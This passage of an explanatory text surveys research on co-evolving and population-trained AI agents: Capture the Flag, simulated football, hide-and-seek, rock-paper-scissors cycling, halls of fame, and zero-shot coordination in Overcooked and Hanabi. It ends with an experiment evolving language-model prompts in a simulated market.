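1. The agents play thousands of games in parallel, with teammates and opponents from the same population. Each agent learns from its own games by gradients, using its internal rewards.
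2. The program rates every agent by the results of its games.
3. From time to time, it compares an agent with another one drawn at random. If the first is clearly weaker, it discards its own network and copies the other's, together with the other's internal rewards and learning settings.
4. Each copied reward or setting has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down.
5. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change in this way again.

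The ratings are Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two teams have ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, the first team's estimated chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400))

Jaderberg and colleagues rated a team by adding up its members' ratings, so two copies of an agent rated 950 have a 24% chance of beating two copies of an agent rated 1,050.

This is true selection, because varied copies of stronger agents replace weaker ones, and each agent's rating depends on others that are also changing. Evolution changes what the agents are rewarded for rather than mutating their networks, and gradients change their behaviour. MERL also combines evolution with gradients, but keeps the individual rewards fixed.

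*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes the method's original use, tuning the training of neural networks. The method's main weakness is that it greedily copies whatever works best at the moment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. Good hand-made schedules keep this rate high for much of the training. Population-based training can produce worse networks because it doesn't follow such a schedule.

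The trained agents were much stronger than people experienced in such games. A team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. Quick reactions and good aim helped the agents, and 80% of their tags hit the target, compared with 48% of the humans' tags. But when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than the humans did.

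The researchers also sorted short stretches of play into 32 kinds of behaviour, because winning alone doesn't show that the agents coordinated. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common towards the end, when evolution had doubled the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag. The counts don't show whether the agents gave up following because they found something better or lost a useful skill.

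An agent trained by self-play (against itself), with fixed rewards for game events, learned to play but levelled off below strong human players. The agents trained in a population did far better, but they also had evolved rewards and a different network design, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of the population alone.

### From chasing the ball to passing it

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) measured teamwork more directly in simulated two-against-two football. Each player is a two-armed sphere that can accelerate, turn and jump. A match ends with the first goal or after 45 seconds. The population had 32 agents, and the program drew four at random for each match. An agent's rating therefore reflected its results with many teammates. This reduces the credit assignment problem because the effects of good and bad partners average out.

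When an agent's expected win rate against another randomly chosen agent fell below 47%, it copied that agent's network and some of its settings. Evolution again adjusted the rewards. Agents could earn points for running towards the ball, moving it towards the opponents' goal and scoring, and they lost points for conceding. Passing earned no reward, and the reward for running towards the ball could hinder it by drawing both teammates to the same place.

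At first, both players chased the ball, as Luke's football teams had done in 1997. Over time, evolution reduced the weight of the reward for running towards the ball, and teammates spent more time at least 5 metres apart. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank almost to zero before growing again late in training, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend.

Liu and colleagues counted a pass when two teammates kicked the ball consecutively, and an interception when the next kick came from an opponent. Neither total changed much during training. But passes of more than 10 metres, on a pitch 24 metres long, became far more common, while the number of interceptions over that distance stayed about the same. Eventually there were as many long passes as long interceptions.

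Since two teammates can kick the ball in turn by accident, the researchers also tested a situation where passing was clearly the best choice. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. Early in training, the player always tried to dribble. Over 100 trials, there were no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, there were 76 and 56. Interceptions fell from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27.

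A third test replaced parts of what an agent observed with false information, such as a different position for its teammate, and measured how much its choice of action changed. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, and increasingly so between 5 and 20 billion training steps. The three tests are good evidence that the agents took their teammates into account, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because the agents were not compared with teams trained on a fixed task.

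The opponents also may not have to evolve at the same time. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021), players learned the same kind of football in three stages: alone, one against one, and two against two. In the last two stages, they played against experts from the stage before. Without a population, they learned to dribble, feint, intercept the ball and play as a team, so skilled opponents from an earlier stage of training may be enough.

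### Hide-and-seek without a population

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), teams of one to three hiders play against teams of one to three seekers. The arena contains walls, boxes and two ramps, and agents can move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider earns 1 point per step if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if any of them is visible. The seekers get the opposite.

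Six strategies appeared one after another:

| Total games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away from the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
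| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Agents could ride a box because a quirk in the simulation let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Baker and colleagues hadn't expected the last two strategies.

This is an arms race but, strictly speaking, not co-evolution, because there was no selection. All the agents shared one network, trained with gradients through self-play. Giving each agent its own network also produced all six strategies but took more games. Baker and colleagues point out that they needed neither population-based training nor evolved rewards.

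The evidence for teamwork is weaker in hide-and-seek than in football. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues consider this a division of labour, but two hiders that ignored each other might also lock more boxes than one, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of coordination.

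This experiment does include a comparison without opponents, in which Baker and colleagues rewarded other agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents handled the boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions defined a situation, but much less when the definition included more detail. As with novelty search, the designer had to choose what counted as new. Competition didn't require this choice, but it did require varied arenas, since fewer strategies appeared when the arenas varied less.

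### Winning in circles

Each new strategy in hide-and-seek built on earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, every strategy that beats the current one loses to another. Suppose 60% of population A plays paper and 20% plays each of the other moves. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, scissors earns population B 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, paper earns 0 and rock earns −0.4. Scissors therefore spreads in B, which makes rock the best move for A, and so on:

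| Step | Most common in A | Most common in B | What spreads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Rock | Scissors in B |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | Rock in A |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | Paper in B |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | Scissors in A |
| 5 | Scissors | Paper | Rock in B |
| 6 | Scissors | Rock | Paper in A |

Every change improves results against the current opponents, but after the sixth step both populations are back where they started. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) ran this game in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* with two populations of 20 players, each with its own probabilities of choosing the three moves. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but whenever one population favoured a move, the other gained by exploiting it. A full cycle took about 45 generations.

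Cycling and forgetting occur together. Once few players in A choose paper, players in B gain little from being able to beat it, so selection no longer maintains that skill, and B has to relearn it when paper returns.

Football teams can form the same kind of circle. Liu and colleagues played a million matches between ten trained teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. The teams' Elo ratings were misleading because they ranked B first at 1,084 and A fifth at 1,016, as if B should usually beat A. Since a single number can't represent a circle, Liu and colleagues judged their agents by how well they did against all three teams.

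### Did the team improve, or only change?

If both sides improve at the same rate, their win rates stay the same. A team's score can even fall while it is learning. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept dropping after they learned to stop seekers from riding boxes, probably because small teams often didn't have time to lock all the boxes.

One way to detect progress is to test current teams against opponents from earlier generations. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed this in 1995 with a chart called a CIAO plot ("current individual versus ancestral opponent"). The program saves the best player of each population in every generation. After the run, each saved player from population A plays the saved players from population B up to the same generation, so A's player from generation 50 plays B's players from generations 0 to 50. The chart shows each result as a shaded square in a grid.

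If A has made steady progress, its players beat their oldest opponents most easily, and the shading changes smoothly. Regular cycling produces diagonal stripes. In the rock-paper-scissors table, A's rock in step 3 beats B's current scissors, draws with B's rock from step 1 and loses to the paper B played in the previous cycle.

Real plots are rarely this clear. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in published work, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular stripes. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested this with players that were small programs and could respond to an opponent's earlier moves. Useful mutations were now harder to find, and the time until the next one varied. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan.

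Then they switched selection off, so that every player had the same chance of reproducing however well it did. The populations now changed at random, but the plot was still tartan, so the pattern can't be used to tell cycling from random drift. The difference did show up when they plotted how often the best players chose each move. With selection on, paper in one population regularly followed rock in the other. Such a plot is easy to make for three moves, but for a football team, someone first has to decide which features of its play to track.

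Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. A plot of performance against past opponents shows only the second kind. Researchers can estimate the third by testing the team against opponents from separate runs, which it has never met.

Human opponents can serve the same purpose. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in a pair of Capture the Flag agents. On changing maps, the testers won only 25% of games even after twelve hours of practice. But on one fixed map, they could win consistently after six hours by learning the agents' favourite routes and avoiding them. Playing against each other had apparently not taught the 30 agents in the population to avoid such habits.

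### When one side wins everything

Competition can also fail because one side is too strong. When every member of one population beats every member of the other, this causes loss of gradient, as when a child loses every chess game to a grandmaster. Researchers call this disengagement when it happens in competition.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), demonstrated that selection can stop working when one population gets too far ahead. They used two populations, hosts and parasites, each with 25 strings of 100 bits. When two strings met, the one with more 1s won. The parasites had an advantage because their mutated bits became 1s with a probability of 75%, compared with 50% for the hosts. In a typical run, every parasite came to beat every host, so selection could no longer distinguish between members of the same population. Random mutation then pulled the parasites back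 towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50, and both populations lost much of what they had gained. One of these periods without selection lasted about 250 generations.

Their remedy was to stop rewarding parasites for winning as often as possible, as Hillis had done. If *x* is a parasite's number of wins as a share of the best parasite's, its fitness is

*f* = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²

This is highest when *x* equals λ, a setting between 0.5 and 1. The table shows the fitness for three values.

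| Wins relative to the best parasite | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | **1.00** | 0.89 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.94 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | **1.00** |

With λ at 0.75, a parasite that sometimes loses has more offspring than one that always wins. Some hosts then win, so selection can favor them over those that lose. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the same run but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250, the long breakdown didn't happen. When λ was 0.75 from the start, both populations stayed at a high level throughout. The rule has to act before every parasite wins every contest, because at that point they all have the same *x* and therefore the same fitness.

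More variety doesn't necessarily have the same effect. In a second game, hosts had to match the bits of parasites that could play in two different ways. Cartlidge and Bullock tried a common method for keeping populations varied, giving more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. The hosts split into two groups of specialists, each helpless against the other kind of parasite, and stopped improving. With λ at 0.5, the hosts became generalists.

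Handicapping deprives hosts of the strongest possible opponents. The best value of λ also changes during a run, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no automatic way to set it. To reduce the problem, Jaderberg and colleagues favoured matches between players of similar skill, so that the result of each game was uncertain. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so neither can get far ahead unless the game favours one side.

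### Keeping old opponents

The usual remedy for forgetting is a hall of fame. Colby and Tumer used stored past teams to help score new candidates, but Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the idea in 1997 as a way to store opponents. The program saves the best player of each generation and tests new candidates against a random selection of the saved players. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that now plays mostly rock still faces players from earlier generations that play paper, so it can't specialise without losing some matches.

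Nolfi and Pagliuca compared this method with three others on simulated robots, with one predator chasing one prey in an arena 3 metres square. They ran each method ten times, for 75 billion steps per run, and then tested the best robots from all the methods against each other. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher for predators that catch the prey sooner and for prey that avoid capture longer.

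| Method | Where the opponents come from | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | Best robots of all past generations | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Filtered hall of fame | The same, but without those that others outperform | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shared hall of fame | Best robots of ten separate populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Strong current robots, with a test against all others | 0.57 | 0.72 |

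All four methods made progress in the long run, but with the first three, later robots sometimes did worse than earlier ones. The difference between the plain and the filtered hall of fame could be due to chance. The shared hall of fame was clearly better than the plain one, which suggests that past opponents are more useful if they come from different populations. In a single population's hall of fame, many robots are close relatives with similar behavior.

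The best method keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, with no store of past robots. Every 20 generations, it copies ten of the predators, trains the copies against ten strong prey, and then tests them against all 80 prey. A copy replaces one of the worst predators only if it does better in this test. The prey evolve in the same way. This removes changes that help against the ten training opponents but hurt against the rest.

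Even these robots had weaknesses. One generally successful predator started spinning in place whenever a certain prey moved back and forth in front of it. The study also involved no teams, so it shows how to avoid forgetting but not whether doing so improves coordination.

A league extends a hall of fame by also setting how often each past player is used as an opponent. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), calculates the mixture of past players that is hardest to exploit, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with a player that always plays rock, the first addition is paper. The hardest mixture to exploit is then paper alone, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the collection, the mixture is a third of each, which no new player can beat, so the process stops. DeepMind's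 AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that also included players trained only to find the weaknesses of the main ones. The computation required grows with the collection, because PSRO needs results for each pair of players, and 100 players form 4,950 pairs.

Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, tried a solution that needs less computation, using a single fixed opponent called a marker. A candidate's fitness combines its result against the marker with its average result against the current population. The program replaces the marker only when candidates meet certain conditions, so the standard of comparison changes slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary evolution ended farther from the ideal equal mix than it had started, while evolution with a marker came very close to it. In a version with 1,000 moves, the marker made little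 difference.

Shi and colleagues also tested two games in which the players have to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. The table shows the average probability, over 30 runs, that the players chose the intended joint outcome.

| Method | Stag Hunt | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with a marker | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
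| Ordinary evolution | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| PSRO | 0.23 and 0.23 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

Ordinary evolution already coordinated almost perfectly, so the marker had nothing to improve. PSRO, which came close to the ideal mix in three-move rock-paper-scissors, reached the stag in only about a quarter of runs. Training against a mixture of past players helps when every strategy has a weakness that another can exploit. In the Stag Hunt, two hare hunters have no such weakness. Neither can gain by changing alone, so a new player trained against hare hunters will hunt hares too.

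## Do co-evolved agents work with partners they have never met?

Agents that evolve together usually work badly with outsiders, even outsiders that are just as good at the task. In Floreano and colleagues' experiment, for example, a robot moved from a colony that signals food to one that signals poison would head for the poison. Agents work better with strangers after training with many different partners, though researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the partners themselves.

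### How a private convention forms

Two agents that meet head-on can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use this as an example of a problem with two equally good solutions. Suppose passing earns 1 point, colliding earns 0, and 60% of a population keeps left. With random partners from the same population, keeping left earns 0.6 on average and keeping right earns 0.4. In the infinite-population model, the share that keeps left rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four generations. Another run that happens to start with 40% keeping left ends with nearly everybody keeping right.

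To find out whether agents depend on such habits, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose two of four runs settled on each side, and every pair makes ten attempts to pass:

| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (right) | Run 3 (left) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (right)** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Run 3 (left)** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
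| **Run 4 (right)** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Agents average 10 with partners from their own run (the diagonal), but only 3.3 with partners from other runs (the other cells). The diagonal alone would suggest that all four runs had solved the problem.

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner never met in training, without practising together first. An agent may still adjust to its partner during the game. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, tests this without human volunteers, but it can mislead. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own. In two-player games with a maximum score of 25, agents trained by off-belief learning averaged 23.8 in cross-play with each other, but only 3.8 with 40 agents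 trained by other methods. Separate runs of one method can evidently arrive at the same convention, which agents trained by other methods don't share.

### The Overcooked kitchen

Most experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions (or tomatoes, in some versions) into a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced this version in 2019, with five kitchen layouts, to test coordination with people.

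In the Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so one can only pass ingredients and dishes across it and the other has to cook and deliver. In Asymmetric Advantages, either cook could make soup alone, but one is closer to the ingredients and the other to the delivery point. The Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way. In the Counter Circuit, they can save a long walk by passing ingredients over a counter.

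Agents usually learn this game through self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself. These agents may end up using only one of the two pots. If a human partner fills the other pot, the agent waits indefinitely for soup at its own.

Adding selection doesn't necessarily help. Carroll's group also tried population-based training, the method behind the Capture the Flag agents, with a population of three. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes how such agents played with people. In the Coordination Ring, the agents delivered soup in only one direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, they filled the pot but never delivered the soup, even when their human partner was busy.

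### Training with a fixed pool of partners

Fictitious Co-Play, the method that Strouse and colleagues introduced, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start. Save three versions of each: untrained, half-trained (when it earns about half its final score) and fully trained.
2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96. Only the new agent learns.

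Partners from separately started training runs have different conventions, and versions saved at different points in a run have different levels of skill. Training with this pool isn't co-evolution, because the partners no longer change. The pool is more like a hall of fame filled with partners instead of opponents. The partners stay fixed because, if they went on learning, they could adapt to the new agent instead of forcing it to adapt to them.

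Strouse and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play with self-play, with a population of 32 agents that all learned together, and with an agent trained alongside a neural network that imitated recorded human games. Fictitious Co-Play did best with all three kinds of unfamiliar partner: a second human model, a varied set of self-play agents, and untrained agents. With the human model, it did better even than the agent that had trained with a similar model.

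The next table shows how much the composition of the pool mattered. The numbers are average deliveries in 540 steps.

| Partners in the pool | With human model | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Untrained, half-trained and fully trained | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
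| All three levels, with varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Including weaker partners more than doubled the number of deliveries made with the human model. The number of training runs mattered less. Four runs gave 8.4 deliveries, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8.

In a study with 114 people, each participant played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average than teams with any other agent. People also preferred it as a partner, though their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was only just statistically significant. The Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

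The population of 32 agents that learned together is closer to co-evolution, and it did clearly worse with people. Strouse and colleagues explain that a shared reward encourages all members of the population to play the same way, as in the corridor.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to produce different partners. Zhao and colleagues' method, maximum-entropy population training, rewards the difference directly. It trains five agents by self-play and adds a bonus to the reward for each action:

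bonus = −α × ln(average probability with which the five agents choose that action)

If the agents go left 90% of the time in a given situation and right 10% of the time, the bonus is 0.11α for going left and 2.30α for going right. In most kitchens α was 0.01, so the bonus was small compared with the 20 points for a delivery. The bonus resembles a novelty score, but it compares single actions rather than whole trials.

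The bonus doesn't distinguish between agents that differ from one another and agents that each act at random. If one agent always goes left and another always goes right, their average behaviour is the same as that of two agents that each toss a coin. Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that this becomes a problem when α is too high. With α at 0.04 in the Counter Circuit, the variety of the average behaviour reached 1.79, the value for choosing uniformly at random among the game's six actions.

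As in Fictitious Co-Play, the program then saves three versions of each agent and trains a new agent with this pool. But where Fictitious Co-Play draws partners evenly, this program draws difficult ones more often, because an agent can otherwise get a high average score by doing well with easy partners and neglecting difficult ones. It ranks the partners by how badly the new agent does with them, from 1 for the easiest to 15 for the hardest, and draws each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. The hardest partner comes up in 23% of games and the easiest in less than 0.01%.

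Zhao and colleagues compared this method with self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi, which rewards agents for producing different sequences of actions. The method scored highest in all five kitchens when its partner was a human model, and the bonus and the preference for difficult partners both contributed to this result. In tests with people recruited online, it did best on average and about as well as two people playing together.

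These comparisons have two weaknesses. The human results for self-play and population-based training came from Carroll's earlier study, although the procedure was the same. The Fictitious Co-Play pool came from only 10 training runs, while Strouse and colleagues had found that results kept improving up to about 32 runs. The comparison therefore shows that the bonus makes a small pool more useful, but not that a small pool with the bonus beats a large one.

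The five agents never play with one another, but each agent's bonus depends on what the others currently do. This makes their rewards partly co-evolutionary in Wiegand's sense, although the method doesn't select or copy agents.

### Agents and partners in two populations

Self-play also assumes that one controller can play both roles. That is a poor fit when the roles differ, as they do for a robot arm that lifts heavy parts and a worker who assembles them. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*, therefore evolve agents and partners in separate populations of five. Their method, MAZE, repeats these steps:

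1. Pair each agent with a random partner.
2. Let each pair play, and train both members by gradients on the team's reward plus a bonus for differing from the rest of their own population.
3. Keep all five agents for the next generation.
4. Add the trained partners to an archive of up to 20, unless they are too similar to a partner already there. The program compares partners by the scores they get with each of the five agents.
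5. Sort the archive into five groups of similar partners and take one good partner from each group.

This method is the closest of the three to cooperative co-evolution because both populations keep adapting to each other. But selection acts only on the partners, and gradient updates replace mutation. After training, the five agents vote on each action.

Xue and colleagues tested MAZE in four kitchens where the cooks' abilities or positions differ. In the first, one cook can't handle dishes. The second is Asymmetric Advantages, the third makes its asymmetry stronger, and the fourth is Forced Coordination. The table gives the average reward with a human model.

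| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room with different skills | 61 | 101 | 90 | 119 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 39 | 38 | 92 | 112 |
| Stronger asymmetry | 39 | 56 | 79 | 112 |
| Forced Coordination | 21 | 27 | 29 | 25 |

MAZE was significantly better than both rival pool methods only in the kitchen with the stronger asymmetry. Voting explains part of its lead, since a single MAZE agent averaged 101 in the first kitchen, the same as Fictitious Co-Play. In Asymmetric Advantages, a single agent averaged 96, only slightly more than maximum-entropy training. Xue and colleagues also gave Fictitious Co-Play a pool from only five training runs.

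Changing partners was important. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the simplest version of MAZE kept the same pairs throughout and scored 44 with the human model. Random pairing alone raised this to 101. New partners in every generation made evolution less efficient for Waibel's robots, but in MAZE they stop a pair from settling into habits that only the two of them share. With self-play partners in the same kitchen, however, the full method scored 143, lower than the simplest version's 207 and all the competing methods.

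In a test with eight people in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, MAZE scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy training. With so few people and only one kitchen, the result is weak evidence that MAZE would do better elsewhere.

### Do larger pools help?

A larger pool of partners should help if variety is what matters, but training each partner separately takes a lot of computation. Hui and colleagues put the whole pool into one network, in which all partners share the lower layers and each has its own small set of final layers. A bonus encourages the partners to choose different actions. Hui and colleagues use "evolving games" to mean games in which the pool of possible partners changes over time, but their training method doesn't use selection or mutation.

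The experiments tested pools of different sizes on five-player Hanabi, and maximum-entropy training used the same shared network. The table shows average scores in games with the 40 agents trained by other methods.

| Partners in the pool | Hui and colleagues' method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

Going from two partners to five helped a lot, but both methods did worse with 15 partners than with 8. Hui and colleagues don't explain the decline. In two-player Hanabi, their method averaged 15.95 and maximum-entropy training averaged 15.64, a difference well within the margin of error.

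Without the bonus, all the partners soon chose the same actions. As in self-play, the agent's training scores stayed high even though it did badly with partners it had not trained with.

Another option is to generate new partners from a model of how existing ones behave. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports that agents trained this way worked better with real people than agents trained directly with the simulated partners, including those from Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy training. But a model can't supply strategies missing from its data. In one case, none of the original partners used tomatoes, so the generated partners didn't either, and the resulting agent played poorly with people.

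### Different conventions or unfamiliar situations?

A low cross-play score doesn't prove that two agents have different conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of its own two bulbs. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob can always guess correctly without any agreement. Yet agents trained by self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

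Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked agents fail for the same reason. They trained ten agents by self-play, let every pair play together, and saved every tenth situation from these games. Each agent then continued to train with itself, starting its games from the saved situations. They repeated this ten times during training. No agent learned from a game with a different partner, so two agents couldn't develop a shared convention by practising together. The table compares the scores with those of ordinary self-play.

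| Kitchen | Ordinary, with itself | Ordinary, cross-play | Saved situations, with itself | Saved situations, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations and is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. That is convincing for three kitchens, because two never had a cross-play problem and the saved situations almost solved the problem in Forced Coordination. In the other two, cross-play scores doubled, but 60% of the original gap remained in the Coordination Ring and 42% in the Counter Circuit. Both have a loop that the cooks can follow in either direction, so conventions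 may well explain part of the remaining gap.

Their new version of the game makes it harder for the cooks to succeed without coordinating. Each cook sees only its surroundings, the recipe changes at random, and in the new test kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. In one type of kitchen, this cook can give up a few points to press a button that displays the recipe. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes this as a signal the cooks can understand without agreeing on its meaning beforehand. In a second type, the cooks learn only after a delivery whether the soup was right. In a third, they get neither kind of help and have to interpret each other's actions.

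The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each type. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong deliveries. The other-play method shuffles the ingredients during training so that agents can't attach arbitrary meanings to them.

| Training and partner | Recipe button | Feedback after delivery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with itself | 154 | 145 | 172 |
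| Self-play, cross-play | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| Saved situations, cross-play | −17 | −55 | 112 |
| Other-play, cross-play | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play | 46 | 6 | 1 |

Self-play agents typically put a particular ingredient on a counter as a code for the recipe, and unfamiliar partners misread it. Exposing agents to more situations helped a lot in the third kitchen but didn't solve the problem. Fictitious Co-Play did best in the first two kitchens, but it still scored far below self-play agents paired with themselves.

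In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues also questioned the focus on partners. They kept a single partner and varied the task, training agents on a huge number of computer-generated kitchens. These agents worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent has to learn general habits of cooperation if it can't rely on a routine for one kitchen.

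### In defence of varied partners

Researchers who favour varied partners have a good reply to the first challenge. Gessler's agents trained only with themselves, but their saved situations came from games between different agents, so the method still used partner variety as a source of situations. Fictitious Co-Play may also benefit from varied situations. Its half-trained partners leave dishes in odd places and stand in the way, and perhaps that is why they helped so much. On this view, both sides are describing the same benefit, and the open question is whether collecting situations is a more efficient way to get it.

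Gessler and colleagues acknowledge that they used a relatively small pool for Fictitious Co-Play in the new kitchens. A larger pool might do better, although Hui and colleagues' results suggest that size alone won't be enough.

Training on varied tasks removes only the conventions that depend on a particular task. Delivering soup clockwise is useless in a kitchen without a loop, so training on many kitchens discourages that habit. But keeping left works in every corridor, so an agent trained with a single partner could learn this convention in every kitchen and still collide with a stranger who keeps right. An experiment that varied partners and kitchens separately and then together, with the same total amount of training, would show how much each kind of variety helps agents coordinate with new partners.

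### Coordinating during the game

An agent cannot learn in training which of two arbitrary codes a stranger will use. Suppose there are two recipes, and the cook who can see the order puts a plate on the left or right of the counter to signal which one was ordered. An agent that always interprets "left" as onion soup will be wrong with half of all strangers, however long they play, while one that watches the result of the first delivery can work out the code and get every later order right. Gessler and colleagues built their second type of kitchen to test this ability, and none of the methods they tried learned it well.

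Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that teams should be able to coordinate while they work, instead of relying only on what they learned in training. They propose a coordinator that sees the whole team's state and occasionally sends each agent a role or goal, while the agents still choose their own actions.

In one example, there are as many lanes as agents, and each lane has room for one agent. If four identical agents choose lanes at random, each has a 58% chance of a collision, and in very large teams the chance rises to 63%. A coordinator avoids all collisions by assigning lanes. Fixed roles learned in training would also work, but only as long as the right assignment stays the same. In a second version, the right assignment changes every 25 steps and the agents can't see the change. The team then needs a new signal at least every 25 steps to respond to every change.

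Lee and colleagues limit their argument to teams with a single operator, such as warehouse robots, where a central system already monitors every agent. They explicitly exclude zero-shot coordination between independent agents. Their proposal wouldn't help a cook working with a stranger unless both received the coordinator's signals and already agreed on what those signals meant.

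## What happens when the evolving agents are language models?

A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights, so evolution can change how these agents act without training them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 copies of one model that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent gets before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

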